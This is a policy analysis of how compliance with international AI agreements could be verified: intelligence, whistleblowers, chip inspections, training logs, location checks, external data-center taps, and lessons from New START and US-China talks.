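National intelligence is the verification method relying on people that is best suited to working without the monitored country's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on countries with stronger ones, which may be unwilling to show their evidence.

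Large AI projects involve many people whom whistleblower programmes or spies could approach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, including 222 core contributors, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, including 712 core contributors. The companies define these groups differently, and the lists probably leave out people who build data centers or supply equipment.

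The number of people who know about a violation matters a great deal. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report from *n* people is then:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 287 people, the chance is 94%. It falls to 57% with 85 people and 18% with 20. A state could confine the secret to a small, closely watched group. Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research could shrink this group further, though they expect some leaders, maintenance workers and human overseers to remain.

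### Do the gaps line up?

Wasil and colleagues accept that every method has weaknesses and propose combining methods in a "Swiss cheese" model. The weaknesses are like holes in slices of cheese, and a violation goes undetected only if every method misses it. The table shows which methods they suggest for covering each other's gaps.

| Method | Main gap | Partners that need no consent | Partners that need inspections or chip features |
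|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Underground or camouflaged sites | National intelligence, energy monitoring | Chip location tracking |
| Energy monitoring | Power use disguised as another industry | Customs data | None listed |
| Customs data | Chips made at home | None listed | Chip factory inspections, chip location tracking |
| Financial intelligence | Purchases with other legitimate uses | Customs data, whistleblowers | None listed |
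| Whistleblowers | False or incomplete reports | National intelligence, financial intelligence | On-site inspections |
| National intelligence | Secret sources, intrusiveness | Satellite images, financial intelligence | None listed |

The survey does not pair customs data with any method that works without a state's consent. If a state makes its own chips, both suggested remedies probably need its consent.

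The value of combining methods also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three methods each catch half of all violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss 12.5% of violations (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so together they catch 87.5%. If they all miss the same violations, together they catch only 50%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. If half of violators are careless and half are careful, and each method catches 80% of the careless ones and 20% of the careful ones, each method still catches half of violators overall. If the methods fail independently within each group, three of them together catch 74% of all violators. They catch 99% of the careless ones but only 49% of the careful ones, who would presumably include a government hiding a major AI project.

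Several methods can fail for the same reason. A small site gives off less heat, uses less power, needs fewer imported chips and employs fewer people. Domestically made chips leave no import record and require no payment to a foreign chip maker. A front company can mislead both customs officials and financial analysts, because they see the same sham purchase.

Hiding from one verification method can make another more likely to work. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to avoid satellites. It might need to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, and that company's employees could reveal the project.

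Combining methods helps only if they can detect the same violation. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to exploit whichever of the four tasks the verifier does worst. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence mostly help find hidden hardware. Together with whistleblowers, they would make it risky to build a very large secret data center from imported chips. They offer much less protection against a forbidden training run in a declared data center. Electricity use might hint at such a run, but a state without access to the data center would otherwise depend on whistleblowers or its own spies.

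## What do inspections and features built into chips add?

Inspectors inside a data center can count the chips instead of estimating their number from the cooling equipment. Together with features built into the chips, inspections could also show what a lawful data center is computing, which is the main thing that satellites, customs records and payments don't reveal.

### What inspectors would look for

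If every AI chip has a unique identifier, inspectors at a data center would start by comparing the chips in the racks with the state's declared inventory. From the number and type of chips, they can also calculate the site's peak FLOP per second and check it against an agreed limit. They would then look for signs of tampering and examine records of large training runs.

For checks on hardware, Wasil and colleagues cite the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts on nuclear material. Each seal has its own identifier and shows damage if opened. But stored uranium can sit untouched for years, while technicians have to replace broken chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing center, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and inspectors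 would need an explanation for each broken seal.

Inspectors at a chip factory would look for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and come only from the Dutch company ASML. These machines show what kinds of chips the plant could produce. Their number and the plant's floor area set an upper limit on output. Inspectors could also take samples, including half-finished chips, to check for agreed features.

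The survey cites visits to chemical plants and the inspections planned under the nuclear test ban treaty as precedents for inspecting chip factories. The monitoring of Russia's Votkinsk missile factory is a closer match. American monitors watched its gates from 1988 to 2009 under two successive treaties. Counting finished goods at the exit reveals fewer trade secrets than inspecting the production line, but chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

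Inspectors visiting an AI developer would review code, check safety tests and interview staff. Software is easier to hide than hardware, and Wasil and colleagues concede that a developer could move forbidden work to an organization that isn't registered as an AI developer.

Any of these inspections could be periodic, with visits at agreed intervals, or continuous, with inspectors always on site. A challenge inspection takes place at short notice because another state suspects a violation. It is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No state had requested one by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect.

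Even a challenge inspection might be too slow for AI. The convention lets the inspected state delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country. At the rate assumed earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 70 hours.

### Why inspectors need logs

Chips may hold no trace of a training run after it ends, so Wasil and colleagues think inspectors will probably need chips that log their activity.

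One design for such logs comes from a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. As Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes it, the method has four steps:

1. During training, the chip's firmware periodically copies the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. It converts each copy into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes, and stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
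3. Inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips.
4. They compare the hashes with the developer's record of the declared training run, and can repeat parts of the run to check that the record is genuine.

A hash that matches no declared run would need an explanation. Inspectors wouldn't have to read every log either. If a forbidden run used 5% of a site's chips, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of *n* chips is:

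1 − 0.95ⁿ

A sample of 60 chips gives a 95% chance, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. This assumes that the operator can't alter the logs or remove chips before the visit. Inspectors need the identifiers to detect missing chips, but protecting the logs is a harder engineering problem. Ansari judges that this kind of proof of training still needs research and development, and Shavit himself left secure and efficient versions to future work.

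### Checking where a chip is

Chip location tracking answers a simpler question. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time taken for the reply limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a signal from a server in Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a chip replies to the server in 5 milliseconds, it is not in China. A slower reply proves little, since the network may be busy.

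Avellar and Grunewald report that a basic version has worked on the H100, and they rate the method as highly effective. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They also say a smuggler could cheat by using unusually fast private cables to make a chip seem closer than it is, or by taking control of one of the servers. The method can't follow a chip in transit, because the chip has to be installed and connected to a network before it can reply. If a state kept a secret data center offline, the only clue would be registered chips that had stopped replying.

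NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing location software based on this principle, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips. Customers would opt in, so the software isn't yet a verification system. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as pending in September.

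The Chinese government has treated such features as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. China's objection would probably be weaker if both countries could examine the tracking system and neither controlled it alone, but the American bill is an export control measure and doesn't provide for this.

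Chips without tracking features could still be spot-checked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing serial numbers at random and giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip already smuggled to another country would be hard to return in time. Staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers, and the owner's government would have to tolerate the requests.

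### Getting the chip to report violations

With chip-based reporting, the chip or its networking card would send a signal when it detected forbidden use, such as too many chips connected together or an unauthorized operation. Wasil and colleagues would put the detection mechanism in the firmware, which is software stored on the device, and in the drivers, which let the operating system communicate with the chip. AI developers can easily replace higher-level software, but chip makers usually write the firmware and drivers, so fewer people can change them.

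The survey's closest precedent for features built into chips is NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate graphics cards, launched in 2021. Their firmware and drivers detected when a card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its mining speed by about half. NVIDIA wanted to leave more cards for gamers.

NVIDIA's mining limiter failed. NVIDIA accidentally released drivers that unlocked the first version, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. NiceHash, a mining software company, restored 70% of mining performance in August 2021 and later restored all of it on most of the cards. A full bypass took about a year, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* reported that several outlets had tested the software and found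 that it worked. NVIDIA then removed the limiter from its drivers, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*.

Wasil and colleagues cite the limiter as a model without mentioning any of this, though it had all happened by the end of 2022. The case shows that a chip can recognize a particular kind of work, but that firmware and drivers alone offer weak protection when the owner has physical access to the chip and a reason to break the rules. A government trying to break a limit would have far more resources than NiceHash did, but miners could experiment openly because nobody was going to inspect their machines. Ansari argues that chips for treaty verification don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors would have to look for that evidence, so chip-based reporting would depend on inspections.

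Better monitoring hardware will take years to develop and deploy. The H100 already counts its floating-point operations for debugging, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined adversary. A stronger design would put a separate monitoring processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. Counting from the paper's publication in April 2026, that would be between late 2031 and 2034.

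Millions of chips without these features are already in use. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting those chips or phasing them out. A software update might add location checks to some of them, but it can't add a sealed processor.

### Monitoring from outside the chip

Some later proposals avoid the problem of old chips by attaching the monitoring equipment to the data center. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe two versions that could work with existing chips. Network taps would intercept data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Analog sensors would measure quantities such as power use to estimate the site's total computing. The verifier would then rerun parts of the declared work on a trusted computer and check that the declared jobs add up to that total. If they made up only 70% of it, the operator would have to account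 for the rest.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a detailed design for a tap on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves and passes only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

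Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the verifier receives, so neither side has to trust a processor built by the other. The design is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out through the cables, so it wouldn't directly prevent the work. It also assumes someone is physically guarding the site, since an employee could otherwise walk out with a trained model on a disk.

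These devices make the inspections described in the survey less dependent on chip logs. Inspectors still need a trustworthy record of the computation, but it doesn't have to come from inside the chip. The table compares the main options, using Ansari's readiness ratings for inspections and chip features, and Baker and colleagues' findings for external devices.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Use with chips already sold |
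|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present | Deployable now | Yes |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Some, through a software update |
| Network taps | Whether data traffic fits the declared work | Needs research and development | Some versions |
| Power and other analog sensors | Whether declared work explains the total | Needs research and development | Some versions |
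| Counters and training logs in the chip | How much a chip computed, and for which run | Needs research and development | Limited, and insecure chips may need replacing |

Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms, notes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Baker and colleagues expect that both the chip features and the external devices will remain possible to circumvent until research has made substantial progress.

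Other assessments are more hopeful. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative technology. It finds that rules on AI development in data centers could become verifiable within a few years, with serious effort and, for some agreements, major spending on equipment. That is sooner than Ansari's dates, probably in part because equipment can be added to a data center without waiting for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, an inspector living at the site could watch for unplugged cables and swapped chips while engineers are still designing a tamper-proof enclosure.

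### What happens when inspections stop

The main precedent for this kind of access is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues call these few structured visits, which focused on counting hardware, a "suggestive precedent" for data centers.

When they wrote this in 2024, the inspections had been suspended for more than four years. The two countries halted them in March 2020 because of COVID-19, after each had carried out only 2 of its 18 inspections for that year, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Talks on restarting them failed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its facilities, complaining about its own access to American sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*. Russia suspended its participation in the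 treaty in February 2023.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

The years without inspections under New START were a rare test of national technical means alone. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*, the United States detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's central limits. But for three years in a row, the State Department reported that without inspections it couldn't confirm Russia's compliance with the limit on warheads. Satellites can't detect the warheads inside a missile or the computation inside a data center.

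New START's inspections worked for nine years, which shows that rivals can accept regular visits to some of their most sensitive sites. But they can also withdraw that access when relations worsen, which is when the other side most wants it. An AI agreement that relied on visiting inspectors because better technology wasn't ready would face the same risk. Installed devices might keep recording after inspectors left, but a state could disconnect them.

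### From a satellite image to a chip log

Regular visits to declared sites don't find hidden ones. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Inspectors need other evidence to know where to go, and methods that work without consent are most useful for providing it.

Under Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state may base an inspection request on data from the treaty's global sensor network, on national technical means, or on both. It must obtain that information in a way consistent with international law. At least 30 of the executive council's 51 members must approve the request within 96 hours. Inspectors should arrive within six days of the request and may search up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has used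 these powers. An AI agreement would lack a global sensor network at first, so requests would rest mostly on national technical means.

Suppose a similar rule applied to AI. A satellite image shows a row of cooling towers beside a building too small to need them, on a site its government has not declared. Grid data suggests a steady load of 10 MW, and trade records show more AI chips entering the region than its declared data centers can hold. The building could be a cryptocurrency mine, so none of this proves a violation, but the evidence together might persuade a council to approve an inspection.

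Six days later, inspectors enter the building and find 10,000 H100s. Failing to declare them is already a violation. The inspectors compare the serial numbers with a register to learn who bought the chips, then read a sample of the chips' logs to see whether the site has been training a model. If the chips keep no logs, the inspectors can establish the site's computing capacity but probably not what it has computed.

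At the rate assumed earlier, the site could have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP during those six days, a fifth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. With 100,000 chips, it could have completed two such runs. The test ban's timetable may therefore be fast enough for a site near the limit of satellite detection, but it is too slow for a much larger one unless analysts spot the building before its chips start running.

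The state could also refuse entry. In February 1993 the IAEA's board viewed American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and demanded access. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that a state couldn't stay formally compliant by refusing entry.

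### Where US-China talks stand

The United States and China have not agreed to any inspections of AI facilities. Their official talks on AI safety grew out of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access and verification could make those talks fragile. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that in September the two governments agreed to continue the talks and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. By November both the formal dialogue and the emergency channel were moving forward, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

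An incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems, so it requires much less trust than an inspection. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China.

Researchers from China and Western countries have started on some of that preparation. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) propose turning broad goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They also call for research on verification tools that both countries can trust, which might address China's suspicion of features designed in America. Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is hiding something, whereas Shih,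 Song and colleagues look first for arrangements that both governments could accept. They say that finding these will take further research, testing, and discussions with public authorities and companies.
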